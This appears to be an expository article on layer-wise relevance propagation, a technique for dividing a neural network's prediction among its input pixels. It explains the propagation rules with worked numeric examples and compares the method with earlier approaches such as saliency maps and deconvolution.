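# Layer-wise relevance propagation: splitting a neural network's prediction into contributions from its inputs

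## Splitting a prediction into contributions before 2015

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains single predictions of a neural network. It divides the network's output for one input, such as the score for "cat" on a photograph, among the pixels. Each pixel gets a positive or negative share, and the shares add up to the score, at least approximately. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced the method in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. LRP works on an already trained network without changing it.

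Splitting a prediction into contributions helps users check which features a network relies on. A network can do well on a test set by using a coincidence in the data, such as a background that happens to appear with one class, and its accuracy alone will not reveal this. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017), a tutorial by three of the inventors of layer-wise relevance propagation, names medicine and self-driving cars as areas where users need a guarantee that a model relies on the correct features.

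The idea of dividing a prediction into contributions from its inputs is older than LRP. For simple models the division takes one line of arithmetic, and most of the difficulty comes from the additional computation in a neural network.

### Neurons, layers and the output score

A neural network consists of small computing units, the neurons, which sit in successive layers. Each neuron holds one number, its activation. Write $a_i$ for the activation of neuron $i$ in one layer, and take a neuron $j$ in the next layer up. The connection from $i$ to $j$ carries a weight $w_{ij}$, a number fixed during training. Neuron $j$ multiplies every incoming activation by its weight, adds up the products together with a constant of its own, the bias $b_j$, and passes the sum through a non-linear function $g$:

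$$z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}, \qquad z_j = \sum_i z_{ij} + b_j, \qquad a_j = g(z_j).$$

The product $z_{ij}$ is the weighted activation, the amount that neuron $i$ feeds into neuron $j$. The sum $z_j$ is the pre-activation of neuron $j$. A common choice for $g$ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), $g(t) = \max(0, t)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

Suppose neuron $j$ has two inputs with activations 2 and 1, weights 3 and −4, and a bias of −1. The weighted activations are 6 and −4, the pre-activation is 6 − 4 − 1 = 1, and the ReLU leaves it at 1. If the second activation rises from 1 to 2, the pre-activation becomes −3 and the neuron's activation drops to 0.

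The lowest layer holds the input $x$, with one entry $x_d$ per feature, such as a pixel's brightness. Image classifiers are usually convolutional networks, in which many neurons apply the same small set of weights, called a filter, to different patches of the image. These networks often also contain max-pooling layers, in which each neuron outputs the largest of its inputs.

The top layer has one neuron per class. The output score $f(x)$ is the value of the neuron for the class under study, usually taken before the softmax, the final step that turns the class scores into probabilities that sum to one. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the raw scores because a fall in the other classes' scores is enough to raise a class's probability. A yes-or-no classifier has a single output, and Bach and colleagues read a positive value as "present", a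 negative value as "absent", and zero as the point of greatest uncertainty.

### Shares that add up

The problem that LRP addresses can now be put exactly. For one given input $x$, find a score $R_d$ for every feature such that

$$\sum_d R_d = f(x),$$

with $R_d > 0$ where the feature is evidence for the class and $R_d < 0$ where it is evidence against. $R_d$ is the relevance of feature $d$. If the features are pixels, one can colour each pixel by its relevance, and the resulting picture is a heatmap. Bach and colleagues divide all the scores by the largest absolute value, so that they run from −1 to 1, before they assign colours. In one of their colour schemes red and yellow mark positive relevance, blue negative and green a value near zero.

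A linear model's score, $f(x) = \sum_d w_d x_d$, is a sum with one term per feature, so each feature's contribution is its own term, $R_d = w_d x_d$. *Interpreting Individual Classifications of Hierarchical Networks* (Landecker, Thomure and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two features that both have a weight of 2. The input (3, −1) yields 6 − 2 = 4, and the input (−1, 3) yields −2 + 6 = 4. The scores are equal, but the first feature contributes 6 to the first score and −2 to the second.

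A bias complicates the split even for a linear model. If the model adds a constant $b$, that constant belongs to no feature, so the terms $w_d x_d$ sum to the score minus $b$. Bach and colleagues add $b/V$ to the contribution of each of the $V$ features. The contributions then sum to the score, but each includes an amount that doesn't depend on the feature's value. Landecker and colleagues trained their classifier without a bias, which did not reduce its accuracy on their photographs (94 percent, against 93 percent with one).

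The other complication is that a decomposition can satisfy the sum constraint and still be useless. Bach and colleagues give the example of a rule that divides $f(x)$ in proportion to the *absolute* size of each term. On the input (3, −1) the terms are 6 and −2, so the first feature receives 6/8 of the score and the second 2/8, which makes 3 and 1. These add up to 4, as required, but the second feature now counts as evidence in favour even though it lowered the score. Under this rule, every feature with a nonzero share takes the sign of the prediction. A useful decomposition must therefore meet a further condition, and much of the later work on LRP concerns what that condition should be.

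The linear solution also works for any additive classifier, which applies a separate function, linear or not, to each feature and sums the results. Each feature's contribution is the value of its function. *Visual Explanation of Evidence with Additive Classifiers* (Poulin, Eisner and colleagues, 2006) describes ExplainD, a tool built on this principle, and demonstrates it in Proteome Analyst, a web-based system already in use. The method is exact and takes little computation, but it fails at the first layer where features interact, and in a network of several layers they interact almost everywhere.

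### Contribution and sensitivity

Sensitivity analysis is a second way to score features, and it is easy to confuse with the first. It measures how much the prediction $f$ would change if a feature $x_d$ changed slightly, whereas the first method divides the prediction among the features. The basic measure of sensitivity is the derivative $\partial f / \partial x_d$, usually squared or taken as an absolute value.

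In the linear model, the derivative with respect to each feature is its weight. Take weights (5, 1) and the input (0, 3), so that the score is 3. Sensitivity analysis ranks the first feature above the second, scoring them 25 and 1 if the derivatives are squared. Decomposition gives the first feature 0 and the second all 3. Both results are correct. A small increase in the first feature would raise the score quickly, but the feature is absent from this input and contributes nothing. Montavon and colleagues illustrate the difference with a network that detects cars. Sensitivity analysis addresses the question "what makes this image more/less a car?", and decomposition addresses the more basic question "what makes this image a car?". They add that the squared derivatives sum to the squared length of the gradient (the vector of all the derivatives), which measures how steep the function is at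 $x$ and has no fixed relation to its value there.

Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, show the difference between sensitivity and contribution on a photograph of a scooter. The sensitivity map marks stretches of empty street. These can be read as places where adding motorbike-like shapes would raise the scooter score, but they don't explain why the score is already high.

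The term $w_d x_d$ vanishes when $x_d$ is zero, but whether zero means "absent" depends on how the data are coded. Simonyan and colleagues trained their network on zero-centred images, so a pixel value of zero there means average brightness, not darkness. Shifting the coding and adjusting the bias to match keeps the predictions the same but changes the contributions. A decomposition always explains the score relative to some reference state, and in the linear formula that state is the input of all zeros.

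### Why non-linear layers leave the answer open

A single ReLU is enough to spoil the one-line solution. Consider

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 - \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2),$$

which returns the smaller of its two inputs. For the input (3, 2) the ReLU neuron holds 1 and the output is 3 − 1 = 2. How should one divide the 2? Setting either feature to zero brings the output to zero, so both seem equally necessary, which suggests 1 and 1. But the second feature alone fixes the value, since raising the first from 3 to 4 changes nothing, and that suggests 0 and 2. Both answers add up to the score and neither has an implausible sign.

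A natural way to look for a principled choice is the Taylor expansion, which replaces a curved function by a linear one that matches it near a chosen base point. Bach and colleagues consider a base point $x_0$ at which the output is zero, a root, and read off one term per feature:

$$f(x) \approx \sum_d \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_d}(x_0)\,(x_d - x_{0,d}).$$

The same ambiguity arises here because the shares depend on which root is chosen. In the example above, the root (3, 0) gives the features shares of 0 and 2. The root (0, 2) gives them 3 and 0, which exceeds the true output by 1 because the straight-line approximation ignores the bend between the two points. Bach and colleagues advise choosing a root close to $x$ to keep this error small. In the example that root is (3, 0), which gives the first feature a share of 0 even though the output would be 0 without it.

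Even finding a suitable root is hard in a real image classifier. A search in the immediate neighbourhood of $x$ can end at an image that looks identical to the original, so the difference $x - x_0$ explains nothing a person could see. Searching along a straight line from $x$ towards an example of another class is no better, because the line tends to pass through images unlike any photograph. Most trained networks have biases, but Montavon and colleagues point out that a ReLU network without them allows a root next to the origin with no leftover terms. Each feature's share then reduces to its value times its derivative.

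### Gradients, reconstructions and the first backward pass

In 2012 a convolutional network won the ImageNet image classification contest with an error rate of 16.4 percent, against 26.1 percent for the runner-up. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) said there was still little insight into how such models achieved their results.

Zeiler and Fergus used their own tool, the deconvolutional network, which runs the layers of a trained network in reverse. It keeps a single chosen activation, sets all others in that layer to zero, and works back to the pixels. At a max-pooling layer, it puts each value back at the position where the maximum was recorded during the forward pass. It then sets negative values to zero and applies the same filters, flipped. The result looks like a small piece of the original image and shows the pattern that activated the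 chosen neuron. Zeiler and Fergus used this method to find a group of neurons in the fifth layer that responded to grass in the background, although the image patches that activated the group seemed to have little in common.

Deconvolution reconstructs a pattern, and the pixel values of that reconstruction do not sum to any particular quantity. Bach and colleagues make the same distinction, saying that deconvolution aims to reconstruct the image input, whereas they want to reconstruct the classifier's decision.

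Zeiler and Fergus also slid a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. Covering the face of a Pomeranian made the probability of "Pomeranian" fall sharply, and when the face was hidden but a ball was still visible, the network's top prediction became "tennis ball". This kind of occlusion test is easy to trust because it only involves running the network again. However, the drops do not form a decomposition of the prediction. In the two-feature example above, removing either feature lowers the output by the full 2, so the two drops add up to 4.

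Simonyan and colleagues measured how sensitive the class score is to each pixel. Their class saliency map is the absolute value of the score's derivative with respect to every pixel, and for colour images they keep the largest of the three channel values. One backward pass through the network computes the whole map. They tested the maps by using them to locate objects in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest. Their error was 46.4 percent, well behind the winner's 29.9 percent, but their network was trained only on image labels, without object positions. They also showed that deconvolution and the gradient are nearly the same computation and differ only in how they treat the ReLU. The gradient computation blocks the signal where the ReLU's input was negative in the forward pass, while deconvolution blocks it where the backward signal is negative.

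Saliency maps contain information about where the object is, but their values are not linked to the size of the score. Simonyan and colleagues set out to rank pixels by influence, and the magnitude of the derivative may be enough for that. Their motivating example is a linear model in which a pixel's importance is the magnitude of its weight, whatever the pixel's value. A saliency map therefore cannot separate evidence for a class from evidence against it, and it rates a feature equally highly whether the feature is present or missing.

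The closest forerunner of LRP came from outside this line of work. Landecker and colleagues started from the contributions of Poulin and colleagues, which explain only the final additive classifier, and carried them down through the network beneath it. They called the procedure contribution propagation. If $C_j$ is the contribution of neuron $j$ to the classification, a neuron $i$ in the layer below receives

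$$C_i = \sum_j C_{i|j}\, C_j,$$

where $C_{i|j}$ is the fraction of neuron $j$'s value that is due to neuron $i$. These fractions lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1 for each $j$, so nothing gets lost between one layer and the next. Montavon and colleagues credit this paper with proposing the propagation approach.

Landecker and colleagues then chose the fractions for each of the two kinds of neuron in their network. If a neuron takes the maximum of its inputs, the largest input gets everything, and tied inputs share equally. The other kind of neuron compares its inputs with a stored pattern and is more active the better they match. Each input to such a neuron gets a larger fraction the closer it is to its own entry in the pattern. They defend this second rule as agreeing with intuition, but the constraints would have allowed other rules.

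The first of two small experiments used a network with just two stored patterns, an L and an inverted L, and test images that contained both. The correct explanation was known in advance, and the heatmap matched it, with positive contributions around the L and negative ones around the inverted L. The second experiment used a network that distinguished chairs from Dalmatians in photographs with an average accuracy of 94 percent. In 5 of 60 test classifications, however, the background seemed to contribute more than the object. Landecker and colleagues judged this by eye, so the count is rough, but it is still an early example of heatmaps revealing a possible problem that the accuracy figure did not show.

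The method did not yet apply to the networks that had prompted the interest, because Landecker and colleagues derived no rule for a neuron that computes a weighted sum and left convolutions to future work. Their constraint would also have caused problems in those networks. Fractions between 0 and 1 can never reverse a sign, so every plus and minus in the heatmap has to come from the final classifier. In the neuron with weighted activations 6 and −4, the second input lowered the sum, but such a fraction could only treat that input as having contributed nothing or as having helped.

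## The 2015 method of passing relevance back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also works backward from the output, but the fractions it uses may be negative or larger than 1. An input that lowered a neuron's activation can therefore receive relevance of the opposite sign to the neuron's, which could not happen in Landecker and colleagues' procedure. Bach and colleagues define LRP by a set of constraints on how relevance may pass from one layer to the next, and any procedure that meets them counts as LRP. Several formulas do, and they can give different heatmaps for the same network and image.

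### Messages and conservation

The backward pass starts at the output neuron, whose relevance is the score $f(x)$. Relevance then travels down the same connections that carried the activations up. Write $R_{i\leftarrow j}$ for the message from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$, where $i$ is one of the neurons that feed $j$. There are two conditions. A neuron's relevance is the sum of the messages that reach it from the neurons it feeds:

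$$R_i = \sum_{j:\ i \text{ feeds } j} R_{i\leftarrow j}.$$

A neuron also hands on exactly the relevance it has, divided among the neurons that feed it:

$$\sum_{i:\ i \text{ feeds } j} R_{i\leftarrow j} = R_j.$$

The two sums run over different neurons. Bach and colleagues draw a small network in which neurons 1, 2 and 3 are the inputs, neurons 4, 5 and 6 form the hidden layer, and neuron 7 is the output. Neuron 3 feeds neurons 5 and 6 but not neuron 4, so $R_3 = R_{3\leftarrow 5} + R_{3\leftarrow 6}$. Neuron 4 takes input only from neurons 1 and 2, so it divides its relevance between them, and $R_4 = R_{1\leftarrow 4} + R_{2\leftarrow 4}$. In a convolutional network, each neuron takes input from only a small patch of the layer below, so most pairs of neurons exchange no messages.

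To derive conservation, add up the second condition over all neurons $j$ of one layer. The result is the sum of every message between that layer and the one below it. Now group the same messages by the neuron that receives them. By the first condition, each group is the relevance of one lower neuron:

$$\sum_j R_j = \sum_j \sum_i R_{i\leftarrow j} = \sum_i \sum_j R_{i\leftarrow j} = \sum_i R_i.$$

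The same step works for every pair of neighbouring layers. Since the top layer holds only $f(x)$, the relevances of the input features add up to $f(x)$.

The two message conditions are stricter than a requirement that every layer have the same total relevance. If equal totals were the only requirement, a procedure could spread a layer's relevance evenly over the layer below, and a pixel could receive relevance from a neuron it isn't connected to. The message conditions rule this out. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) compares them to Kirchhoff's first law for electric circuits, by which the current flowing into a junction equals the current flowing out.

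A fixed total also makes scores comparable between layers. In *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026) scale the total to 1, so a relevance of 0.1 is a tenth of the total in any layer.

### Why conservation is not enough

The derivation uses no weights, activations or properties of the function $g$, so it holds for a very large class of procedures, including poor ones. For example, if every neuron splits its relevance equally among its inputs, both conditions hold, but the heatmap depends only on the network's wiring, apart from its overall scale, and looks the same for every image.

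Bach and colleagues use the absolute-value rule to show that conservation does not make a decomposition unique or meaningful. The rule divides a linear classifier's score in proportion to the absolute size of its terms, so every share has the sign of the score. It meets both conditions. The ordinary split, which gives each feature its own term plus an equal share of the bias, also meets them, but a feature whose term opposes the score counts as evidence for the class under one rule and against it under the other.

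One can add constraints. Bach and colleagues suggest that a larger contribution should not earn a smaller message. If neuron $j$ has positive relevance and its weighted activations have a positive sum, then

$$0 < z_{ij} < z_{i'j} \;\Rightarrow\; R_{i\leftarrow j} \le R_{i'\leftarrow j}.$$

All of Bach and colleagues' formulas for neural networks satisfy the ordering constraint, but so do the equal split and the absolute-value rule, so the constraint does not exclude the cases that motivated it. A constraint on signs would exclude them. Bach and colleagues noticed that their preferred formula reverses the sign for an opposing input, but they decided not to require this. A year later Samek and colleagues named two further criteria for a good decomposition: the ratio of positive to negative scores, and the relation between a pixel's relevance and its effect on the output. They did not turn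 either into a formal condition.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of methods that split a prediction into a sum, lists layer-wise conservation as an axiom and makes the same distinction. LRP and its relatives all satisfy this axiom, but their propagation rules distribute the total differently, and the axiom cannot determine which distribution is right.

### The plain rule on a network with two inputs

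During the forward pass neuron $i$ feeds the weighted activation $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$ into neuron $j$. The plain rule hands relevance back in the same proportions:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_h z_{hj}}\,R_j.$$

The fractions sum to 1, so the rule conserves relevance. For a network with a single linear layer, it returns the terms of the linear model. Bach and colleagues extend it to non-linear neurons. They argue that the ReLU and the hyperbolic tangent (an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1) both increase steadily and pass through zero, so the weighted activations remain a sensible measure of how much each input contributed. This argument rests on plausibility, and at the end of the paper they list as an open question whether the proportionality can be justified analytically.

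A small example shows how the rule works. Take a network without biases whose two inputs hold 1 and 2. Hidden neuron 1 has the weights 2 and −0.5, hidden neuron 2 has −1 and 1.5, and both are ReLU neurons. The output neuron weights them by 3 and 2. The forward pass is

$$2\cdot 1 - 0.5\cdot 2 = 1, \qquad -1\cdot 1 + 1.5\cdot 2 = 2, \qquad f = 3\cdot 1 + 2\cdot 2 = 7.$$

At the output the weighted activations are 3 and 4 and their sum is 7, so hidden neuron 1 receives a relevance of 3 and hidden neuron 2 a relevance of 4. Each then divides its relevance between the two inputs:

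| | Weighted activations | Relevance | Message to input 1 | Message to input 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden neuron 1 | 2 and −1 | 3 | 6 | −3 |
| Hidden neuron 2 | −1 and 3 | 4 | −2 | 6 |
| Sum of messages | | 7 | 4 | 3 |

The inputs end up with relevances of 4 and 3. Hidden neuron 1, whose relevance is 3, sends 6 to input 1 and −3 to input 2, because input 2 reduced its activation. In this example, we can check the input relevances independently. As long as both hidden neurons are active, the network computes $4x_1 + 1.5x_2$, and the terms of that linear function at (1, 2) are also 4 and 3.

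### Relevance lost to biases

Most trained networks have biases, and a bias is not an input feature. In the version of the plain rule that Bach and colleagues give for neural networks, the denominator is the full pre-activation $z_j$, which includes the bias $b_j$. The messages then no longer add up to $R_j$:

$$\sum_i R_{i\leftarrow j} = R_j\left(1 - \frac{b_j}{z_j}\right).$$

The bias's share of the relevance, $b_j/z_j$, reaches no input. The earlier neuron, with weighted activations 6 and −4 and a bias of −1, has a pre-activation of 1. Its messages are $6R_j$ and $-4R_j$, which add up to $2R_j$, so the negative bias doubles the relevance. With a bias of +1, the pre-activation is 3, the messages are $2R_j$ and $-\tfrac{4}{3}R_j$, and a third of the relevance is lost.

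One way to deal with this is to leave the bias out of the denominator, as in the formula for the worked example, so that the messages become $3R_j$ and $-2R_j$. Another, which Bach and colleagues mention as an option, is to spread the leftover amount over the inputs. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review, writes the bias as the weight of an extra neuron whose activation is always 1, and this neuron absorbs the bias's share. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020) recommends in a footnote training the network with all biases set to zero, which avoids the problem. Without a measure like these, the relevances in a real network add up only approximately to the score.

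### Neurons close to zero and the ε-rule

A second difficulty arises when a neuron's positive and negative inputs nearly cancel. The denominator $z_j$ is then close to zero, and for a fixed $R_j$ the messages can grow without limit. Conservation does not prevent this, because two very large messages of opposite sign can still have a small sum.

In *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Nyiri and Gibaru (2025) report poor heatmaps from the plain rule. They trained a small three-layer network on handwritten digits placed on an uneven grey background. It classified 91 percent of the validation images correctly, but they could learn little about the digit from the pixels with the highest relevance. They called the results on VGG-16, a much larger classifier of photographs, "quite disappointing". They judged the heatmaps from both networks by eye and attribute the poor results to the small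 denominators.

The worked network suggests that the problem is a sudden jump in relevance, not exploding messages. If input 2 rises from 2 to 3.98, hidden neuron 1 has weighted activations of 2 and −1.99 and an activation of only 0.01. Its relevance is also small, 0.03, so the messages are 6 and −5.97, about as large as before. If input 2 rises slightly further, to 4.02, hidden neuron 1 switches off, its relevance falls to zero, and both messages vanish. The output changes only from 9.97 to 10.06, but the relevance of input 1 drops from 4 to −2.

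A year later, the same two researchers described this behaviour in general form. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (Gibaru and Nyiri, 2026) proves that in networks of ReLU and max-pooling neurons, the plain rule is discontinuous where a ReLU neuron switches on or off, whereas a rule that follows only positive contributions is continuous there. In their test on VGG-16, a perturbation with a standard deviation of 0.00001 changed the plain rule's heatmap by 1.5 percent and the other rules' heatmaps by 0.06 to 0.11 percent.

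Bach and colleagues proposed a remedy in the original paper. The ε-rule adds a small constant $\varepsilon \ge 0$ to the denominator, with the sign of $z_j$, so that the denominator always moves away from zero:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon}\,R_j & \text{if } z_j \ge 0,\\[2ex] \dfrac{z_{ij}}{z_j - \varepsilon}\,R_j & \text{if } z_j < 0.\end{cases}$$

Nyiri and Gibaru, among others, write the rule with $+\varepsilon$ in both cases. This makes no difference for an active ReLU neuron, but it can for a neuron with a hyperbolic tangent, because a pre-activation of −1 and an $\varepsilon$ of 1 would give a denominator of zero.

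The $\varepsilon$ term scales each message from the plain rule by the factor $|z_j|/(|z_j| + \varepsilon)$. A small $\varepsilon$ therefore has little effect on messages from a neuron whose $z_j$ is far from zero, but it removes almost all the relevance passed on by a neuron near zero. In the network with input 2 at 3.98, setting $\varepsilon = 1$ in both layers reduces the messages of 6 and −5.97 to about 0.05 and −0.05, and the jump nearly disappears.

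The price is conservation. For a positive pre-activation the messages add up to

$$\sum_i R_{i\leftarrow j} = R_j\left(1 - \frac{b_j + \varepsilon}{z_j + \varepsilon}\right),$$

so the constant absorbs relevance in addition to the bias, and a very large $\varepsilon$ absorbs all of it. Take the original inputs 1 and 2, again with $\varepsilon = 1$ throughout. The output neuron divides by 8 instead of 7 and passes on 2.625 and 3.5. Hidden neuron 1 divides by 2 instead of 1 and hidden neuron 2 by 3 instead of 2:

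$$R_1 = \frac{2}{2}\cdot 2.625 - \frac{1}{3}\cdot 3.5 \approx 1.46, \qquad R_2 = -\frac{1}{2}\cdot 2.625 + \frac{3}{3}\cdot 3.5 \approx 2.19.$$

The sum is about 3.65, so almost half of the score is lost. Input 1 led by 4 to 3 under the plain rule, but now input 2 leads. This is because hidden neuron 1, which passes more of its relevance to input 1, has the smaller pre-activation and loses half of its relevance, while hidden neuron 2 loses only a third. Scaling everything back up to 7 would not repair the result, since input 2 would still lead. An $\varepsilon$ of 1 is large next to pre-activations of 1 and 2, and a user would normally pick a much smaller one, but what counts as small depends on the typical size of the pre-activations in the network.

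Bach and colleagues also observed that a larger $\varepsilon$ leaves less negative relevance in the heatmap. They suggest this happens because neurons whose positive and negative inputs nearly cancel produce large negative messages for their size, and $\varepsilon$ dampens these neurons most. Their argument is qualitative, and they checked it on a small number of images.

### The αβ-rule and its two sign conventions

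The αβ-rule avoids small denominators by keeping positive and negative contributions apart. Let $z_{ij}^+$ be the weighted activation if it is positive and zero otherwise, and let $z_{ij}^-$ be the weighted activation if it is negative and zero otherwise. Let $z_j^+$ and $z_j^-$ be the sums of these parts over all inputs, each including the bias if it has the matching sign. Then

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = R_j\left(\alpha\,\frac{z_{ij}^+}{z_j^+} + \beta\,\frac{z_{ij}^-}{z_j^-}\right), \qquad \alpha + \beta = 1.$$

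All the terms within each sum have the same sign, so they cannot cancel. Without biases, the positive fractions add up to 1 and so do the negative ones, so the neuron passes back a total of $(\alpha + \beta)R_j = R_j$.

The second fraction divides one negative number by another, so it is positive. With a positive $\beta$, an input that held the neuron down therefore receives relevance of the same sign as one that drove it up. Bach and colleagues use $\alpha = \beta = 1/2$ to illustrate the conservation formula. In the lower layer of the worked network, these values give 3.5 to each input, which doesn't show that the inputs oppose each other. Opposing inputs show up as negative only if $\beta$ is negative, and Bach and colleagues chose $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = -1$ for their heatmaps.

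Members of the same group soon changed the notation. Samek and colleagues put a minus sign in front of $\beta$ and require $\alpha - \beta = 1$, so the same rule now has $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$. Montavon and colleagues add the condition $\beta \ge 0$, which excludes the half-and-half case, and introduce the name LRP-$\alpha_2\beta_1$. Some authors, such as Nyiri and Gibaru, still use the older notation, so readers have to check which constraint goes with a given value of $\beta$. The calculations below use the 2015 sign convention.

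If the output neuron in the worked network applies the plain rule, the hidden neurons again have relevances of 3 and 4. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, only positive contributions count. Hidden neuron 1 sends all of its 3 to input 1 and hidden neuron 2 sends all of its 4 to input 2, so the input relevances are (3, 4). As in Landecker and colleagues' procedure, the fractions lie between 0 and 1, so they can't reverse the sign of the relevance being passed back.

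With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = -1$, hidden neuron 1 sends 6 to input 1 and −3 to input 2, exactly as under the plain rule. Hidden neuron 2 sends −4 and 8, where the plain rule sent −2 and 6. The inputs receive (2, 5). The results differ because the αβ-rule fixes the ratio of negative to positive messages at $-\beta/(1-\beta)$, here 1 to 2, for every neuron. The contributions to hidden neuron 1 already have that ratio, but those to hidden neuron 2 have a ratio of 1 to 3, so the rule exaggerates how strongly its two inputs oppose each other. The plain rule is equivalent to an αβ-rule whose $\alpha$ varies from neuron to neuron, 2 for hidden neuron 1 and 1.5 for hidden neuron 2.

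With a negative $\beta$, the negative messages can never outweigh the positive ones. Bach and colleagues find this reasonable for ReLU neurons, which are active only when their summed input is positive. This limit also means that the user's choice of $\beta$ largely determines how much negative relevance a heatmap contains, so a mostly positive heatmap does not by itself show that there was little evidence against the prediction.

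Conservation under this rule depends on a condition that is easy to overlook: each neuron must have contributions of both signs. The output neuron of the example does not. Its weighted activations are 3 and 4, and the negative fraction is 0 divided by 0. If one counts it as zero, the rule with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = -1$ hands on

$$2\cdot\frac{3}{7}\cdot 7 = 6 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 2\cdot\frac{4}{7}\cdot 7 = 8,$$

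which makes 14, twice the score. There is no negative contribution to take the surplus of 7 back out. The hidden neurons do have inputs of both signs, so they conserve what they receive, and the doubled total arrives at the inputs as (4, 10).

| Rule at the output | Rule below | Hidden relevances | Input relevances | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | 3, 4 | 4, 3 | 7 |
| Plain | α = 1, β = 0 | 3, 4 | 3, 4 | 7 |
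| Plain | α = 2, β = −1 | 3, 4 | 2, 5 | 7 |
| α = 2, β = −1 | α = 2, β = −1 | 6, 8 | 4, 10 | 14 |
| ε = 1 | ε = 1 | 2.63, 3.5 | 1.46, 2.19 | 3.65 |

A neuron with hundreds of inputs will nearly always have both positive and negative weighted activations, so the problem mainly affects small layers. Biases also affect the αβ-rule, although Bach and colleagues introduce it as a method that does not leak relevance. The neuron with weighted activations 6 and −4 and a bias of −1 has $z_j^+ = 6$ and $z_j^- = -5$. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = -1$, its messages are $2R_j$ and $-0.8R_j$, which add up to $1.2R_j$, an excess of 20 percent. The plain rule with the bias in the denominator produced an excess of 100 percent.

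Three of the five rows conserve the score exactly but differ in which input matters more, even though the network and the input values are the same in each.

### The backward algorithm

With a rule chosen, the procedure is short:

1. Run the network forward on the input and store all activations.
2. Set the relevance of the output neuron to $f(x)$.
3. Going down one layer at a time, compute the message along each connection with the chosen rule, and add up the messages that arrive at each lower neuron.
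4. Stop at the input layer and read off the relevance of each feature.

The method takes one forward and one backward pass, like computing a gradient. Bach and colleagues applied it to a pretrained network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, and a modest processor was enough to run the method.

The activation function $g$ appears in none of the rules. It determines the neuron's activation and so affects $R_j$, the relevance that arrives from above, but once $R_j$ is known, the rules divide it using only the terms in the sum. They therefore need no derivatives and apply even when $g$ has jumps. In general, they work for any neuron that applies a function to a sum with one term per input.

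Max-pooling outputs its largest input rather than a sum, so Bach and colleagues treat it as the limit of a generalized mean, in which an input $a_i$ gets a share of the relevance proportional to $a_i^p$. For inputs of 1 and 2, the smaller one gets a third of the relevance when $p = 1$ and about a thousandth when $p = 10$. As $p$ grows without bound, all the relevance goes to the largest input. Bach and colleagues use an approximation for layers that this method can't handle, such as those that rescale a neuron by the activity of its neighbours.

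They also warn that the procedure is greedy. Because each division is based on only one layer, relevance may reach a point further down where no input deserves it, and the rule then distributes it more or less at random.

Bach and colleagues stress that the definition is not "a solution of an objective with a distinct minimum". Gibaru and Nyiri set out to supply such an objective. They start from a reference, a set of fractions for each neuron that records how its inputs contributed in the forward pass. Then they look for the flow of relevance that conserves the total and has the smallest relative entropy to the reference (relative entropy measures how far one distribution is from another). The solution is unique, and if the reference contains only the positive contributions, it is the αβ-rule with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$. Other references give the general αβ-rule, and extending the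 entropy to negative numbers gives the plain rule.

This puts the rules into one family but does not establish which reference is correct. The smallest relative entropy is zero, so the solution reproduces the reference fractions. To get the plain rule, one has to choose the signed contributions as the reference, and to get only positive relevance, one has to leave out the negative contributions. Gibaru and Nyiri likewise describe the rules as the choice of a reference.

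### Taylor expansion of the whole classifier

In the 2015 paper's second method, Bach and colleagues treat the classifier as one function, without using its layers, and take a Taylor expansion around a root, a point where the score is zero. Each feature's share of the prediction measures what it adds relative to an undecided classifier. They argue that the derivative at $x$ itself is unsuitable because it points towards a nearby peak or trough, where the score may well have the same sign as at $x$.

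The 2015 paper describes a way to search for roots using another data point $x'$ whose classifier score has the opposite sign. If $f$ is continuous, it must cross zero on the straight line between $x$ and $x'$, and repeatedly halving the interval finds the crossing. This needs no labels. Each candidate $x'$ yields one root, and one can keep the root with the smallest approximation error or average the results over several. For photographs, the line leaves the range of natural images, as described earlier.

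The worked network shows that a root can fail in other ways. Its hidden activations and output weights are all zero or positive, so its output is never negative and there is no $x'$ with an output of the opposite sign to start from. It has a root at (−1, −2), where both hidden neurons are off, but the derivative there is also zero, so the expansion assigns nothing to either input although the score to explain is 7. The root closest to (1, 2) is the origin, where both ReLU neurons are at their kinks and the derivative does not exist. Just before the origin, on the line from (1, 2), the derivatives are 4 and 1.5, and the expansion gives shares of almost exactly 4 and 3, in agreement with the plain rule.

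That agreement depends on the network having no biases. With biases, the line from $x$ to a root usually passes through points where neurons switch on or off, and a single linear approximation misses those changes. Bach and colleagues leave both the choice of root and the propagation rule open. LRP's main practical advantage is that it needs no second point. The two approaches can be connected by expanding each neuron separately instead of the whole network, an idea the group later developed into a way of deriving propagation rules.

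### The version for bag-of-words classifiers

When Bach and colleagues submitted the paper in May 2014, neural networks had not yet displaced an older kind of image classifier, the bag-of-words model, which the authors preferred for small training sets. Such a model cuts the image into many overlapping patches and describes each patch by a list of numbers, for instance about edges or colours. It compares these descriptions with a fixed vocabulary of typical patches, the visual words, and records how strongly each word occurs in the image as a whole. The image becomes a vector $x$ with one entry per visual word. A support vector machine then classifies the vector by comparing it with selected training examples $x_i$:

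$$f(x) = b + \sum_i c_i\,k(x_i, x).$$

The weight $c_i$ is positive for examples of the class and negative for the others, and the kernel $k$ measures similarity. These stages are layers of computation, so LRP can pass relevance back through them.

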